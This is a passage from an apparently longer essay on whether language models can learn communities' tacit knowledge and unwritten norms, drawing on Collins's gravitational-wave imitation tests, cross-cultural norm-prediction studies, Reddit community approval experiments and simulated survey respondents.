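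The canal could involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge. If everyone knows that the owner of one leaking sluice gets ten extra minutes to make up for the leak, but nobody has thought to tell newcomers, that knowledge is relational, and someone could write it down. Opening a stiff gate without cracking it is a bodily skill, which farmers need but a chatbot that advises them mostly does not. Knowing how soon after a funeral one may bring up water is collective, because it depends on the family, the season and what people have recently come to consider decent. The argument against language models is therefore strongest for collective tacit knowledge.

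### A sociologist who passed as a physicist

Collins himself supplied some of the best evidence that an outsider can acquire a group's tacit knowledge through language. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he attended nearly every conference that gravitational wave physicists held and talked physics with them over coffee and dinner. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), he recalls that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus, but could discuss the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements. He calls this ability interactional expertise, and distinguishes it from the contributory expertise of people who do the work.

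In a test that the sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues published in 2006, Collins and a gravitational wave physicist answered seven technical questions set by another physicist in the field. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was his, and two thought his answers were the physicist's.

Collins and Evans generalise this into the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a person who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become as fluent as a practitioner in any test that involves language alone. One inspiration was the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who had been severely disabled from birth but was completely fluent in conversation. Collins and Evans did not really believe the hypothesis. In 2007 they began tests with blind people to find out where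 it failed, and were surprised when they found no failure.

These results seem to favour language models, which also learn to talk about things they have never done. If Collins could pass without laboratory skills, lacking a body does not necessarily prevent a model from passing.

Collins replies that learning from text is not socialisation. He and Evans use "language" to mean a shared practice full of tacit understandings, not just words and grammar. Collins learned the language of physicists by talking and arguing with them, and they could tell him when he was wrong. A model in pre-training processes what people wrote to one another but takes no part in the exchange. Post-training does involve correction, but usually by people outside the community.

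Collins also found that interactional expertise fades without contact. By 2015, he had attended only about one meeting a year for several years. That year, he answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational wave physicists, three other physicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the anonymous answers. The table shows the average marks out of 32.

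| Who answered | Marked by gravitational wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew the work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

Collins still did nearly as well as the specialists, but when he marked the answers to a question about why one would build a detector underground, he thought the physicists were all wrong. His own explanation, based on wind and changes in air density, had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground mattered more. A language model's knowledge can become outdated in the same way once its training ends, unless it can look up newer material.

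In the right-hand column, the markers with no connection to the field gave everyone between 17 and 20, so they could not distinguish an expert from someone who only sounded like one. Judges from outside a village would probably have the same difficulty when testing a chatbot's knowledge of the village's water turns.

The test has limits. The organisers of the first one banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove signs of personal style. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* asked an experimental gravitational wave physicist about the ban and learned that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would be better at refereeing a paper than a sociologist who could pass the test, and objected to basing so much on a single case. The 2015 marks are some evidence against the point about refereeing, since the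 other physicists scored only two points more than the social scientists, but answering questions is a different task from refereeing. Similarly, a chatbot that passed as a villager would have shown that it could talk about the canal, but not that a farmer should act on its advice.

### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins thought he could fill his technical gaps with a few emails or phone calls, but recovering his sense of whom to believe was harder. When physicists first detected gravitational waves in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them, so he often could not tell how seriously to take what he read. He told one physicist that an argument seemed very weird, and the physicist replied that it was less weird considering who had made it.

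This kind of judgement also determines what scientists read. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had caused a long controversy, published a paper reporting a link between gravitational waves and gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked physicists about it and found that nobody else had read it, because they had stopped trusting Weber. The paper looked respectable, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

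Collins and Thorne base their case against language models on a similar episode. In a 2014 study, Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor, who argued that the standard type of detector could not work. One recipient said that it was professionally done and that its author knew how to write a scientific paper. The physicists still decided not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little in science, and the same small circle of people kept citing one another. They also recognised the style, and thought the time for attacks on relativity had passed. Collins added that their training had directed their attention elsewhere.

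Collins and Thorne argue that nearly all of these judgements rest on collective tacit knowledge, which scientists acquire mainly by talking in small groups of experts. Language models have no access to those conversations. But several of the reasons leave written traces, such as an obscure journal, a short list of publications or a closed pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn similar criteria from the literature. They object that a statistical measure of what physicists usually discuss would exclude every radical idea, whereas physicists will briefly consider even a wild claim from somebody they respect, as they once did with Weber. One recipient of the fringe paper mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

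The episode is good evidence of how physicists judge, but it does not measure how well a model would do at the same task. The objection about radical ideas also assumes a fairly crude model, since a system that learned from the history of physics could learn that unusual claims from respected people sometimes get a hearing. It would still lack people's current reputations, which physicists discuss freely in conversation but seldom put in print. A village depends on reputations even more. Everyone there may know whether the farmer can trust a neighbour's promise to return a turn of water, but nobody would publish it.

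Collins and Thorne argue more broadly that models improve because of new human writing or manual corrections by developers, not because of better reasoning. Their example is an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about three doors, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and models were solving about a year later. The timing is also consistent with better reasoning. If they are right about communities, though, a change in a village's customs would reach a model only after somebody had written about it.

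Collins and Thorne also accept that the barrier may not last, because models are becoming able to handle speech. They can imagine placing a model among physicists to learn as Collins did, though they think it would still lack a general training in physics, as Collins himself does. They consider unrestricted learning from speech dangerous because scientists limit whose talk counts, and a model that took in everyone's talk would have no such limit. A village that let a model listen to its conversations would have to decide whether to include the household that everybody else ignores. These serious difficulties concern which conversations a model can learn from and how somebody selects them, but they do not show that a record could never contain enough.

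### Working out what experts do not say

Budding argues that a model can have tacit knowledge in a sense taken from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes its behaviour, but no statement of the rule is stored. Davies distinguished this from explicit knowledge, where the rule is stored as a statement, as in an old expert system, and from mere conformity, where the system's behaviour happens to match the rule. For example, the behaviour of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might match both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and we could not tell from its behaviour alone which feature it uses.

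Davies set three conditions for saying that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule. Roughly, these are semantic description (an observer can describe what the system does in terms of meanings), syntactic structure (the system's inputs have a structure that affects how it processes them) and causal systematicity (a common internal cause lies behind all the cases the rule covers). Davies doubted that neural networks could meet these conditions, but Budding argues that some language models do. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which researchers located a model's internal association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris and changed the city to Berlin. The model's answers to related questions then changed to match, and it would mention passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This is what one would expect under causal systematicity, since a single internal change altered many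 related answers.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and some philosophers doubt that such a state counts as knowledge. The experiment also tests how a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, which thousands of documents state, whereas Collins asks whether a model can learn something that nobody has written. Cheng's paper has the same limitation. Cheng argues that the most valuable abilities of language models cannot be reduced to rules that people could read, since otherwise expert systems would have done just as well. But expert systems might have failed because they had too few rules. Even if Cheng's argument is sound, a model could store something that no rule can state and still have learned nothing about one particular canal.

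An experiment on mathematics tutoring addresses the question more directly. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses 700 conversations between tutors and pupils in the first five grades of school. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. An earlier research team had asked expert tutors what they would have written instead, and had also interviewed experts to produce a three-step account of how they respond to mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, examples of the novice and expert replies and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow.

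Cho and colleagues then asked 456 people with no experience of mathematics tutoring to reply to five mistakes each. Some saw steps that GPT-4o had written, some saw the experts' own account, and some saw no steps. People who saw the steps that GPT-4o had inferred from the conversations came closer to the experts' scores than those who saw the experts' own account. The inferred steps seemed to help mainly with communicating a correction. Cho and colleagues conclude that the experts, in Polanyi's phrase, knew more than they could tell, and that the model had recovered some of this knowledge from their behaviour.

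This is the best evidence here against the simple argument, but it has weaknesses. GPT-4o also scored the replies for usefulness, care and how human they sounded, although eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 as a check. No pupil received the replies, so nobody knows whether they would have helped a child learn. Cho and colleagues found that the model did better when it could choose the number of steps, so the experts' account may have done worse partly because it had only three steps.

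Tutoring by text is also an unusually favourable case, because the record contains the pupil's mistake, the expert's whole response and a novice's response for comparison. A canal committee's minutes might record that the household at the tail of the canal got an extra turn at the water, but omit that its owner had helped to repair the bank and that two members had stayed silent out of respect. If the committee also recorded the circumstances of each decision, a model might well infer some of the unstated rules its members follow. But few committees keep such records, and members may behave differently once they know someone is keeping them.

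Li thinks better records would help with only one kind of metis, operational metis, which is familiarity with a particular system, such as a pilot's knowledge of a harbour. Machines can gradually take this kind over. What Li calls constitutive metis is lost when it is written down, because it forms during the encounter. A doctor discussing treatment with a dying patient cannot look up what the patient means by quality of life, since the patient may never have put it into words and may work it out during the conversation. Similarly, the bereaved neighbour on the canal may have no settled view about his missed turn until the farmer asks him, and his view may depend on how she asks.

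If a patient clarifies her wishes by talking about them, there is good reason not to expect the answer in any record of past cases. This argument is weaker against a system that takes part in the conversation, since she could also clarify her wishes while talking to a chatbot. Li responds that such a judgement requires a person who bears responsibility for it. That may be right, but it concerns who ought to decide, and whether a model meets that requirement doesn't depend on what it has learned.

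### When a tradition meets a new case

Suppose a model had learned every decision the canal committee ever made, along with the circumstances of each. In every recorded drought, a missed turn passed to the next household down the canal, which always happened to have the driest field. The records fit a rule that gives the turn to the next household in line equally as well as a rule that gives it to the household with the greatest need. If the next household then installs a storage tank that keeps its field damp while the field beyond it is dying, the two rules assign the turn to different households for the first time.

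The villagers may never have distinguished the two rules. If so, their past practice contains no answer for a model to miss, though the model might still correctly predict the committee's decision. Li cites Wittgenstein's remark that any course of action can be made to agree with a rule, so a community's continuing practice has to settle what the rule means in a new case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that legal terms have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases. The philosopher W. B. Gallie went further, holding that people can legitimately go on disputing how to apply concepts such as fairness.

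In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre treated such disputes as part of a living tradition, which he described as an argument that people carry on through history, partly about the tradition's purpose. Some villagers may think the rotation exists to give every household an equal share, and others that it exists to keep the crops in every field alive through the summer. Both sides can appeal to the same history, and with the storage tank they have to say which purpose matters more. A model that treated the most common past decision as correct would favor one side of that argument, probably without any of its users noticing.

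A model could still help the villagers see that the two rules now give different answers, understand the case for each, or learn how other canal villages dealt with storage tanks. It could also forecast the vote, but a forecast that seven of ten households will probably favour the next in line gives the other three no reason to agree. A village elder has no more evidence from the past than the model does, but her answer can settle the matter if her neighbours accept it, and they can hold her to it when her own turn comes.

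## Predicting what communities approve of

The farmer would benefit from knowing what her neighbours would accept, even though a forecast of the canal committee's vote cannot settle who ought to get the water. Researchers test this kind of forecast by asking many people how acceptable a behaviour is and comparing their answers with a language model's predictions. Two studies by overlapping teams in Sweden seem to contradict each other. In one, models predicted Americans' average judgements better than nearly all the American participants did, but in the other, models were poor at predicting which of 90 societies would be more tolerant of a given behaviour.

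### The average American judgement

The American study in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, whistling and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a job interview and a church. In the United States, 555 people had each rated 50 of these scenarios in January 2023, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released that February, to estimate the average American rating of every scenario. They did this five times and averaged the estimates.

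GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were off by a mean of 0.68 points. All 555 participants' own ratings were further from the average than the model's estimates were. However, participants had to choose whole numbers, while the model could use decimals. When the researchers rounded the model's estimates, its error rose to 0.75 points, and two participants were closer to the average than the model.

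In August 2025 the team repeated the test with three other models. GPT-5 came closer to the average than 99.1% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 99.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 98.0%. After rounding, the figures were 97.8%, 98.7% and 96.0%. GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation, slightly more than GPT-4.5's, but its average error was larger, at 0.81 points. GPT-5 was therefore better than GPT-4.5 at ranking scenarios, which matters for telling which of two acts is ruder, but worse at placing them on the scale, which matters for telling whether an act is acceptable at all.

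Few people write down how acceptable it is to whistle in a lift, so these results are good evidence that models can learn some unwritten norms from traces in text. But the models also made similar mistakes. Americans rated reading in church at 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 was too low by 4.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.5. Strimling and colleagues suggest that these models treated reading as a private distraction, whereas participants thought of hymns and scripture. GPT-5's estimate was too high by 1.6 points.

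All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, possibly because films and novels often show such kisses but rarely show them annoying anyone nearby. All four also rated mumbling at the movies too low, between 1.0 and 1.9, while people rated it 4.0. The models may have missed that mumbling, usually a fault, is considerate in a cinema. These explanations are guesses, since the researchers did not look inside the models. There is clearer evidence that the models shared errors. When one rated a scenario too high, the others tended to do the same, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between their errors, so asking a second chatbot is a weak check on the first.

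### Own opinions and guesses about others

The people and the models did different tasks. Participants gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the average. Suppose a woman would rate reading in church a 2 but knows that most Americans would rate it a 6 or 7. The study would count her rating as an error of more than 4 points, even though she is right about the norm.

Strimling and colleagues reply that when people judge whether something is appropriate, they mostly report what they think the shared standard is, not what they personally like. This is plausible for belching at a family dinner. It is less convincing where people misjudge one another, as the landlords did about renting to unmarried couples, because a participant's own rating is then a poor guide to what they believe others think.

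*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, largely answers the objection by comparing six models with 320 people who also had to estimate what Americans think. The models clearly did better than the average person. This is a weaker result than beating nearly everyone, but the comparison is fairer. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each act were simply right or wrong, even though the question was about an average.

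The people made different mistakes, so averaging several people's estimates cancelled out many of the errors. Averaging several models' estimates helped little because the models made the same mistakes. Combined estimates from people and models were more accurate than either alone. If the same holds in a village, a newcomer would learn more by asking several residents what their neighbours would think than by asking several chatbots.

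### How a model can miss every difference between societies

A test in one country cannot distinguish knowledge of that country from knowledge of what people find rude almost everywhere. In the table's invented example, people in two societies rate talking and singing on a bus on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

| | Society A | Society B | Difference (A minus B) |
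|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, people's average | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Talking, model's estimate | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Singing, people's average | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Singing, model's estimate | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The model correctly ranks talking above singing in both societies, so it would score perfectly on a test of ranking within either one. None of its estimates is off by more than half a point, and its average for each behaviour across the two societies is correct. But it predicts no difference between the societies, when people in A are one point more tolerant of talking than people in B and one point less tolerant of singing. Someone in B who asks whether she may sing on the bus will be told that people mildly disapprove, when in fact they do not mind.

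Real models can do well without knowing anything specific to a country, because people in different countries agree about so much. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports on a worldwide survey that found the similarities between societies to be much greater than the differences. A model that knew only the world average for each behaviour would therefore seem fairly well informed about any single country. To find out whether a model knows anything about a particular country, researchers have to compare societies on the same behaviour.

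### Four models and ninety societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) makes this comparison with data from that survey. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) on the scale used in the table above. The researchers gave each model the name of a society and a scenario and asked for the average rating. They started with GPT-5, from August 2025, and registered two predictions based on its results before querying GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. Both predictions held for all three newer models.

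The study measured two things for each scenario. The first, the size of the differences between societies, is the spread of a model's 90 estimates divided by the spread of the 90 survey averages. A value of 1 means the right amount of variation, and a value below 1 means the model understates the differences. The second, the pattern of the differences, is the correlation across societies between the estimates and the survey averages, which is high only if the model correctly identifies which societies are more tolerant of that behaviour. The table shows both measures alongside the more familiar test of how well a model ranks the 150 scenarios within a society.

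| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation across societies | Spread relative to the survey | Respondents further from the average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 58% |

All four models ranked behaviours well within a society, but the differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as those the survey measured, and correlated only weakly with them. Random error in the survey explains little of this. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, the models' spread between societies was still only 0.47 to 0.54 of the survey's. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

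Within a society, the models' ratings of different behaviours spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's average ratings did, so the models were not generally avoiding the ends of the scale. But they understated the differences between societies, which made the societies look more alike than they are.

The right-hand column can be compared with the American study, in which models beat at least 96% of participants. GPT-5.4 beat fewer than half of participants on average across 90 societies, with a range from 2% in one society to 92% in another. The models still had the advantage of estimating an average, while people gave their own opinions. The studies used different model versions and scales, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the drop.

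Some evidence suggests that norms vary between societies in regular ways that a model could learn. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) predicted 76% of the variation in norms about 19 morally contentious behaviours in 42 societies from three factors: how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that type. That figure doesn't cover everyday behaviours, and it may include variation between behaviours as well as between societies.

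### Kissing, flirting and reading a newspaper

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but 0.12 for bargaining, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The ranking was very similar for the other three models.

The survey asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider the main problem with it. Models distinguished societies best on behaviours that people tended to call vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless. This relation remained after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed about each behaviour, so greater variation does not fully explain it.

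Eriksson and colleagues think people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so training text may contain more about them. For example, travel advice often warns visitors about kissing in public but seldom explains where people dislike newspaper reading. The researchers treat this explanation as provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. If it is right, predictive systems may give poor advice about local customs. A rule about whether a guest should accept the first offer of food is probably more like the rules about talking than those about kissing. People who share such a rule rarely have a reason to write about it, and outsiders may not notice it.

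Poor coverage of less developed countries does not seem to be the whole explanation. The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of that relation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how sharply its people distinguished between scenarios in the survey. The researchers also measured how much of each society's departure from the world average the models reproduced, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The regional averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies and from 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. The models were therefore no better at reproducing what is distinctive about Western societies, even though so much of their training text comes from there.

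### Asking in the local language

The main test used English prompts, although people had answered the survey in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated part of it in the survey languages of 16 societies, including Kinyarwanda for Rwanda and Persian for Iran. This improved accuracy modestly, raising the average correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and lowering the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The models' predictions had also varied too little between societies, and using the survey languages removed between 22% and 69% of that shortfall, depending on the model.

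Changing the language of a question can make a model's estimates differ more between countries without making them more accurate. In another test, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 about each country in its own language instead of English, the spread of its estimates rose from 0.41 of the survey's to 0.80, but the estimates tracked the measured differences no better. When they asked it about all four countries in Turkish, the spread was 0.74 and the estimates tracked the differences less well than in English. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did become somewhat more accurate when asked about each country in its own language, though a test of four countries leaves much uncertainty.

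Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When researchers put the questions to the models in Arabic, they changed only the country's name, so any difference between the answers had to come from what the model associated with that name. The researchers calculated how much a model's estimated difference between the two countries rose for each point of measured difference, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relation. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so none of the models recovered the difference in either language. The survey had not asked about kissing in Saudi Arabia, so the comparison left out the subject on which models usually did best. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that a village will get local advice simply by writing in its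 own language, because many communities may share that language.

### When the user does not name a place

People seldom tell a chatbot their country when they ask a question. To find out which society a model's ratings resemble by default, Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to rate all 150 scenarios with no society named, and compared the results with its ratings for 90 named societies. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the default ratings were closest to the model's ratings for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States just behind.

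The default matched Americans' actual survey answers much less closely. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how close their survey answers were to a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A user who doesn't name her country therefore tends to get an answer that reflects the model's estimate of American norms, which is itself partly wrong. The practical effect may be small, because the models' estimates for different countries are so similar that a user who does name her country often gets nearly the same answer.

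The models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed over time. An earlier survey had covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003, so the researchers asked each model to estimate both present ratings and those of twenty years earlier. Always guessing that a norm had loosened would have been right for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65%, and the other three models for 46% to 52%. Some of the correct estimates came from ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, a change that many people have written about. Without those scenarios, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were clearly related to the measured change. The two surveys questioned different people, so the measured changes are imprecise. Still, a community's elders would probably expect an adviser to know which of its rules are recent.

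### Missing knowledge or a poor question

Eriksson and colleagues caution that their analyses cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for their results. The models may have learned little about particular societies, or they may have learned more than the prompts drew out. A model might, for instance, have learned a good deal about Algerian manners but be unable to reliably convert that knowledge into a number between −2.5 and 2.5.

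The language tests suggest that the prompts were part of the problem. Translating a question into Persian adds no information about Iran, so where translation made the estimates more accurate, the model must already have had the information. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, without mentioning a survey, made less difference, as did using a scale from 0 to 100. In every combination of model and prompt, the estimates still varied too little between societies. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated intermediate reasoning before answering and GPT-5.4 did not, but all three understated the differences by similar amounts.

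The distinction matters more to developers than to users, because asking a better question costs developers much less than collecting new data, while users get the flattened answer either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which might do better for either reason.

The survey's samples were not representative. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. To check whether this could explain the weak correlations, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students. Its predictions correlated with students' answers at 0.30, compared with 0.28 when the prompt asked about people in general. On three questions about values, including belief in God, the survey's differences between societies also matched those in representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. The survey is therefore a reasonable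 guide to how countries differ, but a poor guide to communities unlike its respondents, such as an elderly farming village.

### What online communities reward

Online forums are often communities in the sense that their members share practices and hold one another to them, which is rarely true of countries. Forums also leave convenient records of what their members approve of. On the discussion site Reddit, members of thousands of separate communities vote comments up or down, and a comment that is popular in one community may do poorly in another.

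Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested whether models could recognise such local approval. They collected 75,000 comments posted in 2016 and 2017 in 15 communities, including AskHistorians, which expects careful answers, and 2007scape, where players of an old online game trade jokes. Half of the comments scored in the top 5% for their community and half in the bottom 70%. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

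GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got the best result of any model that relied on a prompt alone, scoring 0.62 when the prompt included a description of the community and the comment to which the author was replying. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that reasons before answering, scored at most 0.57. ModernBERT, a much smaller program that the researchers trained on a community's votes, averaged 0.74. A filter that preferred less toxic comments scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

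The researchers read 150 comments that GPT-4o had misjudged to learn why it failed. It often treated short, witty remarks as low-effort and a gaming community's inside jokes as irrelevant, and it penalised swearing that members did not mind. In expert communities such as AskHistorians, it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Goyal and colleagues suspect that post-training caused these errors by teaching models a general idea of a helpful and inoffensive answer. That would fit the errors, but the study did not compare models before and after post-training.

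With plain prompts, the models missed more than 80% of the popular comments, probably in part because of how the question was worded. The models had to judge whether a comment was in the top 5% for its community, but half of the comments in the test were. A model that took the question literally would have answered no most of the time. Telling the models to consider the community's values cut the miss rate by almost 30 percentage points, but did little or nothing to improve their ability to tell popular comments from unpopular ones.

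The answer format may explain some of the gap between 0.62 and 0.74. The prompted models answered only yes or no, so they could not rank two comments that got the same answer, which usually lowers a score based on ranking. But small language models that the researchers trained on votes also gave one-word answers, and they reached 0.70 to 0.71 with the same context that GPT-4o had. The format therefore does not explain the whole gap, and training on votes clearly helped.

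Goyal and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that recognising local approval requires training on data from the community concerned. When they trained ModernBERT on votes from all 15 communities together, it scored 0.73, almost as much as the separate versions trained on one community each. The combined version may have learned mostly what Reddit users in general reward, or it may have learned local preferences, since a comment's subject often reveals which community it came from. Votes are also an imperfect proxy for approval. Early comments attract more of them, and people tend to vote for what is already popular, so no program could predict them perfectly from the text.

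### Reactions to particular events

Knowing what a community generally likes is easier than knowing how it will respond to something new. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) compared these two abilities in *Handle with CARE*. They used 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 from 2020 and 9,947 comments on them from members of 207 Reddit communities, taking at most the five most popular direct replies to each post. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote one comment for each post. The models were given the article alone, the article and the community's name, or both of these with the community's description and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every real and simulated comment, and the researchers grouped the tones into positive, negative and neutral attitudes.

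Naming the community helped the models predict broad profiles, such as which communities were more negative overall, but did little to help them predict reactions to a particular article. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude in 63% of cases with the article alone, 62% with the name, and 60% with the description and step-by-step reasoning. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were 59%, 63%, and 62%. Members disagree among themselves, so even the most popular real comment matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time, while tones picked at random matched 40%. The models were therefore not far below a realistic maximum, but much of their success came from predicting negative reactions, which was often correct during a pandemic. When a community's reaction was not negative, the simulated comments were consistently too negative.

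Sarcasm shows how a profile can improve while the individual predictions get worse. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the article alone. Adding the description and step-by-step reasoning lowered the model's figure to 22%, but the share of its comments whose tone matched any of the real replies to the same post also fell, from 36% to 31%. The model matched the overall amount of sarcasm but not when people used it, just as the canal prediction had the right range of hours but assigned them to the wrong households.

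The results also varied widely between communities, which the averages don't show. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the community's name, it matched the local tone better in 79 communities and worse in 85. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better in 95 and worse in 75. With the description and step-by-step reasoning, the newer model did better than with the article alone in 88 communities and worse in another 88. Wen and colleagues decline to guess which kinds of community benefit, because they do not know all 207 well enough. Members of a community would have to check the answers themselves to find out whether telling a chatbot who they are makes its advice better or worse.

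## Using simulated respondents in place of people

Checking a chatbot's answers takes up community members' time, and answering a full survey takes more. Some researchers and companies therefore have a language model answer the survey in people's place. They tell it to reply as a person of a given description, collect many such replies, and analyse them as if people had given them. Suppose a district office wants to know what 200 canal households think of a plan to meter their water. Instead of sending somebody to ask them, it could generate replies from 200 simulated households overnight.

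### From a description to a synthetic population

Lisa Argyle and her colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and it became known as silicon sampling. They gave a model people's demographic details and tested how well it predicted their votes. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, follow a recent version of the procedure:

1. The researchers choose a combination of attributes, such as a man in his forties who was born in the United States.
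2. They turn it into a persona, which may be a short interview transcript or a description in the first or second person.
3. They add a survey question with its possible answers and tell the model to reply with one of them.
4. They put a few of the simulated person's earlier answers into the next prompt, so that later answers can depend on them.
5. After the last question they start again with a new respondent, and continue until they have a synthetic population.

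Simulated respondents with the same description still differ, because the model's answers are partly random and the questions come in a different order each time. Most earlier studies skipped the fourth step and asked each question separately, so only the description connected one simulated person's answers.

### Simulating people from long interviews

Some of the best results come from giving the model far more than a description of a person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an automated voice interviewer to ask 1,052 American adults about their life stories and views on society for about two hours each. The same people then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire, played games for real money, and took part in five experiments.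 They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's responses were.

The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September 2026. It answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey as each participant, without seeing that person's answers to the questions being tested.

| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
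|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Claude with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Claude with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographic details, as in most silicon sampling, a model from late 2026 barely did better than giving everybody the most common answer. Given the interview and survey answers together, it closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own answers. Its score of 72.8 is 92% of the 79.5 for people's own consistency, but giving everybody the most common answer would reach 75% on the same scale.

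A conventional program that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions got 72.6% right. Claude's advantage was therefore that it didn't need anyone's answers to the question, which is useful when a question is new.

The interviews and survey answers also improved predictions of personality, raising the correlation with people's own scores from 0.73 to 0.86. They did not improve predictions in the games, where people decided, for example, how much money to share with someone else. The average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for people's own second attempts. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money. This is a serious weakness for simulating a village that shares water, where much depends on what people will give up for a neighbour.

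Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulated samples, such as too little variation and attitudes that follow political ideology too closely. The fuller material removed about half of the typical distortion, including 57% of the shortfall in variation. But collecting it takes two hours per person, and an office that had two hours with every household could ask about the meters directly. The interviews would be worthwhile only if the office used them for many later questions.

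### Predicting the results of experiments

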